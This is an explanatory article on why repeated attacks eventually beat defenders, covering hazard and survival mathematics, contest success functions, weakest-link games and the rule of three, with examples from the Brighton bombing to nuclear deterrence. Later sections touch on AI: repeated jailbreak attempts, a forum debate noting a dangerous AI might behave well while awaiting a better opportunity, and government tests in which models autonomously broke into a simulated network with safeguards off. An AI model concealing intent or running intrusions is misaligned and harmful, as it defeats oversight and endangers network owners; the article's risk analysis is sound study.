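# Repeated attack attempts and the defender who must succeed every time

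## Why holding every time is harder than succeeding once

In many conflicts, the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time. A terrorist group needs one bomb to reach its target, but the police have to stop every bomb. Defenders of computer networks, borders and power grids face the same problem, as do developers of AI systems when even one serious failure in a very large number of runs would be too many. Economists and security researchers study this imbalance using probability theory and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

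The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, famously described this asymmetry after bombing the Grand Hotel in Brighton on 12 October 1984. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying there for the Conservative Party conference. Patrick Magee had planted the bomb a month earlier, five floors above her suite (McIntyre, *The Iron Lady and the IRA*, 2024). It killed five people and injured more than thirty, but Thatcher escaped unhurt. Later that day the IRA claimed responsibility and told the government, "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always."

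Taken literally, the statement means that the defender can be much luckier than the attacker on any given day and still lose in the end, because an attacker who fails can try again. The statement was also a bargaining position. The IRA coupled it with an offer of peace, by which it meant British withdrawal, and a government that accepted this reasoning would have had a reason to take the offer. Thatcher refused, though she expected more attempts. *The Brighton bomb* (National Archives, 2014) quotes a note she wrote six days after the explosion, saying she suspected the bomb would be "the first of a series".

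### Attempts, periods and breaches

A few terms make the claim precise enough to calculate with. The attacker needs one success, and the defender has to prevent it. An attempt is one try at getting past the defence. A period is a unit of time (a day, a month, one battle) in which the defence either holds or fails. A breach is a successful attempt. It may be final, as an assassination is, or repairable, as the theft of a password usually is. The hazard is the chance of a breach in a period, given that none has happened before. The condition is needed because a prime minister who dies in March, for example, is no longer at risk in April.

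What counts as a breach depends on the attacker's goal. Five people died in the Brighton bombing, and few would say that the hotel's security held. Yet the IRA said it had been unlucky, because it considered the attempt on Thatcher a failure.

Now suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the others. A single attempt then fails with chance 1 − p. The chance that n attempts all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case the attacker gets through at least once, so the chance of at least one breach is

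1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and one attempt a month, the formula gives these figures:

| Attempts (n) | Time at one attempt a month | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one month | 1% |
| 12 | one year | 11% |
| 120 | ten years | 70% |

The defender in this table stops 99 attempts in 100. The defence will most likely hold for a year but will most likely fail within ten, because the attacker gets more chances. Neither side becomes better or worse over that time, and the hazard stays at 1% a month.

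Adding up the chances of each attempt overstates the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred and twenty attempts at 1% each would add up to 120%, which is impossible. The sum is too high because it counts cases with several successes more than once, even though the defender loses at the first success.

When attempts differ in their chances of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 minus the product of the defender's chances of holding against each attempt. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) uses this version of the formula for a set of targets attacked at the same moment. The calculation is the same whether an attacker tries twelve doors on one night or one door on twelve nights. In practice the two can differ greatly, because over twelve nights both sides see what happened and can respond.

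### How effort becomes a chance of winning

So far p has been a given number, but in a real conflict it depends on what the two sides do. Economists express that dependence with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning a battle. If the attacker puts in effort a and the defender puts in effort d, the usual formula for the attacker's chance is

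a^r / (a^r + d^r)

The exponent r sets how reliably the greater effort wins. Two values of it serve as the standard cases.

With r = 1, the function takes its lottery form, in which a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. An attacker who puts in 1 unit of effort against the defender's 3 wins a quarter of the time. The defender must put in 99 times as much effort as the attacker to reduce the attacker's chance of winning to the 1% in the table above.

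As r grows, the weaker side's chance shrinks. With 1 unit of effort against 3, it falls from 25% when r is 1 to 10% when r is 2, and to less than half a percent when r is 5. When r is infinite, the function takes its auction form, and the larger effort is certain to win. Unlike an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, the contest uses up the losing side's effort too.

The two forms amount to different views of how much luck there is in a fight. Brighton looks more like a lottery. Had Thatcher been in her bathroom, a few metres from where she was, the IRA would probably have killed her, according to McIntyre, and neither the bomber nor her guards had any control over that. A safe that can withstand a drill of a certain power, and no more, is closer to an auction. The auction form is less of a special case than it looks. Kovenock and colleagues point out that in a single contest, where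 each unit of effort costs the same as the last, any r above 2 has equilibria with the same payoffs as the auction. (An equilibrium is a pair of plans such that neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone.)

### Weakest links and best shots

A contest success function covers one battle. Working out the outcome of a whole conflict also requires a rule for combining battles, and the two rules that matter most here come from Hirshleifer's 1983 paper on public goods, *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Public goods benefit a whole community no matter who provides them. Economists had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out that it sometimes gets only the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) and sometimes only the largest (the best-shot rule).

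Dikes around a low island follow the weakest-link rule, because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch however high the rest are. The best-shot rule fits cases where anybody's effort might secure one overwhelming prize. If several gun crews fire at a single incoming missile, one hit is enough to stop it.

A city's defense can depend on its weakest part or its strongest, as Varian explains in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. A wall of uneven height protects the city only as well as its lowest point does. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest may matter. Varian also found that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people share the work, if some find effort more burdensome than others do. A larger group is likely to include someone who finds the work more burdensome than anyone in the smaller group did, and that person sets the level for everybody.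 If all the members are identical, the size of the group makes no difference.

Time has a similar effect. A guard's worst night in ten years is likely to be worse than their worst night in ten days. Even a guard who is equally careful every night can fail through bad luck. The 120 months in the table all carry the same risk, and the defense still probably fails in at least one of them.

Hirshleifer's dikes faced the sea, not an enemy, whereas an intelligent attacker looks for the lowest dike. In a conflict, a weakest-link defence fails as a whole if any one part, or any one period, fails. The attacker plays by the best-shot rule, under which only the most successful attempt counts. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) applies this to terrorism and uses the IRA's statement as one of its examples. A government's defence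 can be weakest-link for physical reasons. The bomb that brought down Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that another airline had first screened in Malta. A defence can also be weakest-link for political reasons, if voters treat any successful attack as proof that the policy has failed. Spain's government was the favourite to win the election held three days after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but it lost.

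The defender can be the side breaking the law. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) give the example of a price-fixing cartel, whose secret is only as safe as its most careless member keeps it. The antitrust authorities are the attackers in this case, and they need to succeed only once.

A defender who is much stronger in every battle can still be more likely than not to lose at least one. Kovenock and colleagues give an example with four targets and the lottery form, in which holding all four is worth 200 tokens to the defender and breaking through at any one is worth 40 to the attacker. In equilibrium the defender spends 16.1 tokens on each target and the attacker spends 3.2, so the defender wins each battle about five times out of six. The defender's chance of winning all four is (5/6)^4, or 48%. Clark and Konrad (2007) found in *Asymmetric Conflict* that when there are many fronts, the defender's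 expected payoff falls to zero even with an advantage at each of them, and that the defender sometimes does best to surrender without a fight.

The attacker's best plan depends on which contest success function applies. Under the lottery form, each additional token used on a target adds less to the chance of winning it, so in equilibrium the attacker spreads effort over every target. Under the auction form, spreading effort thinly is useless, so the attacker strikes at most one target, chosen at random, with a random amount of force.

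Kovenock and colleagues tested both forms with 96 students at Purdue University. Under the auction form, the students who played the attacker mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Under the lottery form, they didn't. They attacked at most one target more than half the time, and all four less than a quarter of the time. Perhaps people who know that one success is enough naturally put everything into one try, even when the mathematics recommends otherwise. The result is a reason to be cautious about using an equilibrium to predict how real attackers behave.

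Most real defences mix the best-shot and weakest-link rules. In *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (2015), Kovenock and Roberson study networks that an attacker wants to cut in two. Suppose that two bridges join the halves of a town. The attacker has to destroy both, so the defender needs to save only one, and the best-shot rule now favours the defender. If each bridge has an independent 10% chance of falling, the town has only a 1% chance of being split. But if the town could split at many places, each with its own pair of bridges, the defender has to hold every place, so the weakest-link rule applies across them. Backups lower the chance of a split at each place (p) but not the number of places the defender must hold (n).

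### What the slogan takes for granted

The IRA's arithmetic rests on four assumptions that its statement does not mention.

- Attempts are independent. The formula multiplies the chances of holding, which is legitimate only if the result of one attempt says nothing about the next. Ten tries at the same lock with the same key are not ten independent attempts.
- Retries are free. In the formula n can grow for as long as the attacker likes, at no cost. Arce and colleagues mention a model of just such a "committed" attacker, who loses nothing by carrying on and stops only on running out of targets or suffering defeat. The IRA was not in that happy position: after its first London bombings, in 1973, police arrested the bombers at Heathrow airport as they tried to leave.
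- The defender learns nothing. The chance p is the same at the hundredth attempt as at the first. After Brighton the British authorities stopped giving advance notice of the prime minister's engagements outside Downing Street and drew up new security plans for the State Opening of Parliament, according to Time's *New clues, tighter security*. Attackers can learn as well, which pushes p the other way.
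- One breach is final. The formula stops at the first success, as if nothing that came afterwards could matter. The IRA believed that killing Thatcher would make Britain withdraw from Northern Ireland. It had killed Lord Mountbatten, a cousin of the Queen, in 1979, and Britain had stayed. Many breaches, moreover, are ones that a defender can repair.

If all four assumptions hold, the slogan is correct, because enough attempts will make a breach almost certain however small p is. If some of them fail, the 70% in the table may be far too high, or too low if the attacker learns faster than the defender.

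## How the chance of a breach builds up over many attempts

The 70% in the earlier table was calculated with a hazard that stays at 1% a month for ten years. In real conflicts the hazard changes as both sides learn, so a more general formula lets it vary from one period to the next.

Call the hazard in the first period h₁, in the second h₂, and so on. To reach the end of period n without a breach, the defence has to hold in every period, and the chance that it does, which statisticians call its survival, is the product

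S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The formula does not require the periods to be independent, because each period's hazard is the chance of a breach given that the defence held in every earlier period. Independence matters only when somebody uses the first period's hazard for all the others.

The product for S can be approximated using a sum, which is easier to work with. When h is small, 1 − h is very close to e^(−h), where e ≈ 2.718. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so S is approximately e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazards so far. A monthly hazard of 1% for 120 months gives H = 1.2 and a survival probability of 30.1%, compared with the exact figure of 29.9%. The approximation always overstates survival, and the error is large when hazards are large. For a single period with a 50% hazard, it gives a survival probability of 61% instead of 50%.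 The chance of a breach is about 50% when H reaches 0.7 and about 95% when H reaches 3.

If the hazard is a rate that applies at every instant, e^(−H) is exact. *The Failure Rate Function*, on MathPages, warns against calculating a failure rate by dividing the chance of failure by the time. A component that fails at a rate of 1 in 100 per hour will almost certainly fail within 100,000 hours. Dividing its chance of failure, which is nearly 1, by the number of hours gives a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per hour, which makes the component look a thousand times more reliable than it is. The same mistake would make any defence that fell early in a long period look stronger than it was.

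### Whether a defence can hold for ever

In *Nuclear War*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman likened nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays every day with a 600-chamber revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone who plays with six chambers, but will still eventually die from it. Hellman counted every small war, false alarm and stray missile as another pull of the trigger. He concluded that halving the world's nuclear arsenals would not make nuclear war any less inevitable.

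His argument works for any hazard that stays above some fixed positive level, however low, because H then grows without limit. It fails if the hazards shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Provided that no single period makes a breach certain, a defence has some chance of holding for ever if and only if that sum is finite.

Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), S is never more than e^(−H), so S falls to zero if H grows without limit. If H is finite, then after some period the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of at least one breach in those later periods cannot exceed the sum of their hazards, so a defence that gets that far has a better than even chance of holding forever. It also has some chance of getting that far, because only a finite number of periods come first and the hazard in each is less than one.

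A hazard that starts at 10% and halves each period meets the condition. The hazards (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) add up to 20%, and multiplying the chances of avoiding a breach in each period gives about an 81% chance that the defence is never breached. A hazard of 10% divided by the period number does not meet the condition. These hazards (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) also shrink towards zero, but their sum, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so a breach is certain eventually. The table gives the chance that the defence is still holding.

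| Periods | Hazard stays at 10% | Hazard is 10% divided by t | Hazard halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 59% | 81% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 47% | 81% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 24% | 81% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 81% |

A breach that is certain eventually can still take a very long time. When the hazard is 10% divided by t, the chance of a breach reaches 50% after about 530 periods and 90% only after about five billion. For a defender who has to last ten periods, it makes little difference which of the two falling hazards applies. The early periods matter much more. In the halving case, more than half of the total risk over all time comes in the first period.

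The total chance of nuclear war can stay small if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough, though in 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". If the risk halves every year, the total for all time is no more than twice the first year's, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero, as campaigners for abolition have pointed out. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the chance for all time is 5%. Garwin's figure holds only if governments keep cutting the risk at that rate forever, which would be very hard to do.

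### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Suppose a defender believes there is a 90% chance that an attacker can never break the defence, and a 10% chance that each try has a 50% chance of success. The first try then has a 5% chance of success. With that 5%, the formula for independent attempts gives a 92% chance of at least one breach in 50 tries. The true chance is 10%, because more tries don't help an attacker who can never succeed, and a capable attacker almost always gets through within the first few.

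The survival product still gives the right answer if it contains the right hazards. One failed try is some evidence that the attacker is incapable, so the chance that the attacker is capable drops from 10% to 5.3%, and the hazard of the second try is 2.6%. The hazard of the third is 1.4%, and by the tenth it is about 0.01%. Because the hazards roughly halve each time, their sum is finite and the chance of survival levels off at 90%. The hazard falls because the defender learns more from each failure about which kind of attacker this is, although neither the attacker nor the defence changes during the 50 tries.

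When every try has the same unknown chance of success, p, treating the tries as independent and using the average p always overstates the risk of at least one breach. This is because the chance of no breach in n tries, (1 − p)^n, curves upwards as a function of p, so its average over several values of p is higher than its value at the average p. The average number of breaches stays the same. If the attacker keeps going after a breach, 50 tries bring 2.5 breaches on average in both versions of the example, because a 10% chance of 25 breaches also averages 2.5. Correlation between tries therefore helps a defender if the first breach is the disaster, and makes no difference to the average loss if every breach does equal damage. It hurts a defender who relies on backups. If the same flood would destroy both bridges in the earlier example, the chance of losing both is 10%, not 1%.

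Attempts can also affect one another because people react to them. The Strategist argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962.

A defender with many targets has some that are easy to breach and some that are hard, and this mixture changes how losses build up. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies AI models that make many tries at each problem in a set, and repeated attempts to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to answer a request it should refuse. It explains that on any single problem, the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially, as it does with a constant hazard. Averaged over the whole set, that chance shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, because the very hard problems dominate the average once the easy ones have been solved. A defender with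 such a mixture should expect losses to come quickly at first and then much more slowly.

Long losing streaks are also common outside computing. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) reports far more of them than a constant chance of success would produce. The length of a streak correlates only weakly with the quality of the first attempt, although people with the longest streaks should have made clearly worse first attempts if differences in ability were the cause. In the paper's model, people reuse parts of their earlier attempts, so many tries amount to only a few new ones. A hazard that falls over time therefore does not prove that the remaining attackers are incapable.

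### A monthly risk or a single unknown

AI researchers disagree on the same point when they discuss existential risk, the risk that AI will destroy humanity or its long-term prospects. Suppose that running an AI system for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world. If the risk in each month is independent, the chance over five years is 95%. *The role of epistemic vs. aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retracts its author's earlier use of this calculation.

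The post distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about how the world works, from aleatory uncertainty, which is chance in the outcome, as in a fair coin toss. If the 5% is entirely epistemic, there is a 5% chance that the system is deadly from the first day and a 95% chance that it is completely safe. Running it for five years would then be no more dangerous than running it for a day. Surviving the first day would also be evidence that the system is safe, but not strong evidence according to the post, because a dangerous system might behave well while it waits for a better opportunity.

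The replies showed that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not fully determine which risks build up. One commenter imagined a system that turns out to have good or bad values when it is first switched on. That could be pure chance, but it happens only once, so the risk does not grow with time. Another imagined a well-meaning system that goes wrong on 1% of all possible questions. Which questions those are is fixed but unknown, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Yet the risk grows with the number of questions, because each new question could be one of them. Whether a risk builds up depends on whether the attempts share the same unknown. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, also found the distinction too coarse for everything that machine-learning researchers use it to describe.

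The commenters also disagreed about which number to ask people for. One thought that people have much better intuitions about whether a system will ever become dangerous than about its risk per second. The post's author defended rates because many systems might become dangerous eventually but not soon, and a developer might want to run such a system for a limited time. The author added that if most of the risk lies far in the future, people can use the time to prepare. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that it makes no sense to speak of the probability of a nuclear war without naming a period.

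One estimate can include both an initial risk and a continuing one. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of failing as soon as someone switches it on, and otherwise has a hazard of 0.1% a month. The risk over five years is then 10.5%, and nearly half of it comes at the start. Over fifty years the risk is 48%, and most of it comes from the monthly hazard. A system meant to run for a long time therefore needs a limit on its hazard, even if it starts safely.

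### A network that fell every time or never

Attempts can succeed or fail together, as they did in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute set three OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and published the results in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed (a technical fault cut short a twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

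GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If its chance of success had been 50% per run, the probability of that result would have been 1 in 4,096. The result implies, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds on this network at least 78% of the time. Success depended almost entirely on which model was attacking rather than on luck. A defender who had watched GPT-5.6 Sol fail would have learned something about Sol but almost nothing about the next model. Even the evidence about Sol was limited, since the institute noted that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

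*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of $168 and 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a hundred attempts would cost only about $17,000. But repeated attempts help little when success is all or nothing, because the weaker model would still fail and the stronger models succeed without them.

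Some of the test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions of its models. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to incidents, as Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, though it did not give them login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users. However, the institute had spent five months building and securing it and, unlike in earlier tests, had not planted a way in. The lack of a response matters most for repeated attempts, because defenders on a live network might notice the first attempt and change the odds of the second.

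In some tests, a model succeeds on only some of its attempts at the same task. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that, on an easier network from the same institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. At a 30% success rate per attempt, making ten independent attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 97%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. This average could have risen because the newer model succeeds more often on each scenario, or because it always succeeds on some scenarios where the older model always failed.

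### What a clean record is worth

Often a defender knows little except that n attempts have failed. The simplest way to model this is to treat every value of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, as equally likely at the outset. Statisticians call that a uniform prior. For a given p, the chance of n holds is (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 1)

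The result also has a proof without calculus. Suppose we pick n + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is p, and each of the n attempts gets one of the others. An attempt succeeds if its number is below p, so all n attempts fail exactly when p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that all n attempts fail is 1/(n + 1).

The chance of n holds is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 holds is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the defence holds against the next attempt after n holds. This is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the hazard is 1/(n + 2). The hazard is one half before the first attempt, 1 in 12 after ten holds and 1 in 102 after a hundred. The hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite sum, so a breach is eventually certain. But a defence that has held n times has roughly an even chance of holding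 another n times.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that a uniform prior puts half its weight on values of p above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events. In their example, a dye used in medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. With a uniform prior, the next patient's estimated risk is 1 in 169, or 0.6%. With a prior based on experience of the old dye, it is 0.022%, more than 25 times lower.

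Engineers who assess safety-critical software can avoid choosing a single prior by using conservative Bayesian inference, described in Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). The assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, considers every prior that agrees with that belief, and reports the worst result. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that a program fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and the program then runs 3,000 times without failing. If the runs are independent, the assessor can be at least 94% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. An assessor who started with 10% confidence could be only 62% confident after the same runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to find the smallest chance of getting through the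 next m uses without a failure, which is what a defender most wants to know.

### The rule of three

A cruder method needs no prior. If n independent attempts have all failed, the hazard is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. The 3 comes from the cumulative hazard, H. If the hazard were 3/n, H over n attempts would be 3, and the chance of no breach would be e^(−3), or about 5%. A higher hazard would make that chance smaller. A hundred failed attempts therefore bound the hazard at 3%, and 3,000 bound it at 1 in 1,000. The rule is meant for more than about 30 attempts. After ten failed attempts it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

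The bound is a poor estimate of the hazard. If the hazard were 3/n, the next n attempts would bring a breach 95% of the time, whereas under the uniform prior that chance is about half. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which is 0.4% after 100 attempts without a breach. They also warn that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose ten doors have each withstood 100 attempts. The rule bounds each door's hazard at 3%, and adding these gives a bound of 30% on the chance that an attacker who tries every door once will get in. But the doors' records together amount to 100 such rounds without a breach, so applying the rule to whole rounds gives a bound of only 3%.

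A cautiously high estimate of the false positive rate can make a true positive seem less likely than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for certain rare disorders in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. The rule's upper bound for the false positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. When Winkler and colleagues used all the available information, the chance was 5.3%. A security team that assumes a high rate of false alarms to be cautious will dismiss real alarms for the same reason.

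The rule fails when the attempts are not independent. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless but can make software look much safer than the evidence justifies. If assessors doubt that the tests are independent and start with too little confidence in the software, testing is futile, because a long run of successes will eventually lower their confidence. In some cases a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A likely reason is that the tests behind a perfect record may all have been similar, while a few scattered failures suggest that the tests varied.

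The rule also fails when future attempts differ from past ones. A hundred failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would have put an upper limit of 3% on the chance of a breach per attempt, but that limit would have been no guide to GPT-6 Astra. Unnoticed breaches also make the count wrong, because they are recorded as failed attempts. Quiet months add nothing to n if a patient attacker is only waiting.

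## How much stronger a defender must be to hold repeatedly

Suppose a defender wants a 90% chance of winning all of ten independent, equally hard battles. A 90% chance in each battle would give only a 35% chance of winning all ten, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. The defender needs about a 98.95% chance in each, since 0.9895^10 is about 0.9. In general, to have a chance q of winning all n battles, the defender needs a chance of q^(1/n) in each.

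The contest success function turns that chance into a ratio of efforts. When the attacker puts in a and the defender puts in d, the defender's odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are (d/a)^r. The defender therefore needs

d/a = (q^(1/n) / (1 − q^(1/n)))^(1/r)

For more than a few battles, this is very close to

d/a ≈ (n / ln(1/q))^(1/r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The term ln(1/q) is the cumulative hazard that the defender can afford over the whole conflict, which is about 0.105 when q is 90%. Spread over ten battles, it allows a hazard of about 1.05% in each, or odds of about 94 to 1.

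The table shows how many times the attacker's effort the defender needs in every battle for a 90% chance of winning them all.

| Battles (n) | Chance needed in each | Ratio if r = 1 | Ratio if r = 2 | Ratio if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 98.95% | 94 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99.895% | 949 | 31 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.989% | 9,491 | 97 | 6.2 |

When r = 1, a defender needs ten times the advantage to win ten times as many battles. The defender needs about three times the advantage when r = 2, and only 1.6 times when r = 5. The required advantage also rises with the certainty the defender wants. When r = 1, a 99% chance of winning ten battles requires a ratio of 994, which is more than the ratio required for a 90% chance of winning a hundred. An even chance of winning all ten requires a ratio of 14.

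### Decisiveness

The exponent r measures how decisive a battle is. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, illustrates it with the history of war. Decisiveness was low before cannon appeared in the fifteenth century, and low again in the First World War, when trenches and machine guns kept either side from gaining much advantage. In the Second World War, aircraft, tanks and mechanised infantry let armies concentrate their firepower quickly, so superior force mattered more.

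Decisiveness (r) matters so much for repeated defence because the defender must be strong enough that losses are rare, and the hazard is then close to (a/d)^r. Doubling the defence halves the hazard when r is 1, quarters it when r is 2 and divides it by 32 when r is 5. But a defender who rarely loses has few defeats from which to estimate r, and a small error in r changes the required ratio a lot. For a hundred battles, that ratio is 949 if r is 1 but only about 300 if r is 1.2.

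These figures also assume that the outcome of each battle depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. In the main alternative, it depends on the difference, so each extra unit of defence multiplies the defender's odds by the same factor. If that factor is e, the defender needs a lead of 2.2 units for one battle, 4.5 for ten and 6.9 for a hundred. Every tenfold increase in the number of battles then requires only another 2.3 units. Hausken expects the two forms to give similar results in most cases, but they differ greatly for a long series of battles. He cites Hirshleifer's view that the ratio form suits open battlefields with full information, while the difference form suits conflicts in which the loser can find refuge and the winner gets tired or distracted.

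### Ten nights or ten fronts

The required ratio is the same for ten battles in a row as for ten at once, but the total effort needed to reach it can differ. A wall that is strong enough on the first night may still be standing on the tenth, but a defender attacked on ten fronts at once needs a wall on each. If r is 1 and the attacker puts one unit of effort into each battle, the defender needs 94 units of wall for the ten nights and 944 for the ten fronts. Guards must be paid every night, so guarding one front for ten nights costs as much as guarding ten fronts for one night.

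Some defences can serve many battlefields at once. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call them infrastructure investments and give the example of a command centre that supports every battlefield with the resources needed to support one.

An attacker also has to divide its force to strike ten fronts at once, but can use all of it on each of ten nights if the force survives. The next table gives the chance of at least one breach by an attacker with one unit of force, against a defence that would stop a single full-strength attack nine times in ten.

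| Attack | r = 1, defence of 9 at each front | r = 2, defence of 3 at each front |
|---|---|---|
| Whole force at one front, one night | 10% | 10% |
| Force divided among ten fronts, one night | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Whole force at one front, ten nights | 65% | 65% |

Dividing its force barely helps the attacker when r is 1 and wastes most of that force when r is 2. Attacking every night helps a great deal in both cases because the attacker returns at full strength each time. Extra fronts hurt the defender mainly because covering them takes more resources.

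### Why a defender with many fronts may give up

The calculations so far assume the defender will put in whatever effort a given ratio requires. In Clark and Konrad's model, each side instead weighs its effort against a prize. The defender wins a prize worth D if it holds all n fronts, and the attacker wins a prize worth A if it takes at least one. Each unit of effort reduces a side's payoff by 1, whether or not the effort succeeds. The two sides choose their efforts for all the fronts at the same time, and the lottery form (r = 1) decides each front independently.

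Each side adds effort at a front until another unit would no longer raise its expected payoff. In equilibrium, the ratio of the defender's effort to the attacker's at every front equals the ratio of their prizes, so d/a = D/A. This ratio stays the same as the number of fronts n grows, even though the defender needs a higher ratio to hold more fronts. With prizes of 200 and 40, the defender puts in five times the attacker's effort at each front, whether there are two fronts or six. To have a 90% chance of holding all ten of ten fronts, the defender would have to value success 94 times as much as the attacker does.

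Write s for the defender's chance of holding one front, which is D/(D + A). With the equilibrium efforts that Kovenock and Roberson give in their survey, the defender's expected payoff works out as

D × s^n × (1 − n(1 − s))

Since 1 − s is the chance of losing a front, the defender loses n(1 − s) fronts on average. Fighting is profitable only if that average is below one, that is, if n − 1 is less than D/A. With prizes of D = 200 and A = 40, the defender's payoff is 32 at four fronts and zero at six. At six fronts, the chance of holding all of them is 33%.

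With more than six fronts, the defender sometimes defends none of them. In equilibrium, it defends all of them with probability D/((n − 1)A) and otherwise none. That probability is 83% for seven fronts, 50% for eleven and 5% for 101. A defender who fights commits n − 1 times as many resources as the attacker at each front, but still has at most a 37% chance of holding them all. Never defending would not be an equilibrium, because the attacker would then send only a token force, which a small defence could beat.

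A local advantage raises the limit on the number of fronts, but some limit remains however large the advantage is. Suppose that hills or walls let a unit of defence take 1/k of the resources that a unit of attack takes. The ratio of efforts becomes kD/A, and the defender fights for certain as long as n − 1 is no more than kD/A. This follows from a formula for unequal costs in Kovenock and Roberson (2012), a comment on Hausken's paper with the same title, *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*. In the example, halving the resources needed for defence raises the limit from six fronts to 11, and cutting them to a tenth raises it to 51.

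The defender remains at a disadvantage even when decisiveness is high. In the first table, high decisiveness lets the defender hold with little effort only because the attacker's effort is fixed. Under the auction form, the defender needs only to match the attacker at each front, but the attacker can aim a large force at any one of them. With the same prizes and four fronts, the attacker is willing to commit up to 40 to a single front, so a defence certain to hold would require 160. In equilibrium the defender holds all four fronts 60% of the time, compared with 48% under the lottery form, and starts to surrender beyond five fronts instead of six.

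### Attackers who switch targets

Hausken studied the attack and defence of weakest-link systems, which engineers call series systems, when some parts are cheaper to attack or defend than others. If one part becomes more expensive to attack, the attacker shifts effort to the rest. The defender is much less able to do this, because neglecting any part would leave that part open. In one of his two-part examples, both sides value the system equally, and the attacker pays twice as much as the defender for each unit of effort. The defender wins at each part two times in three but holds both only 44% of the time. After costs, the attacker gains 26% of the system's value and the defender 15%.

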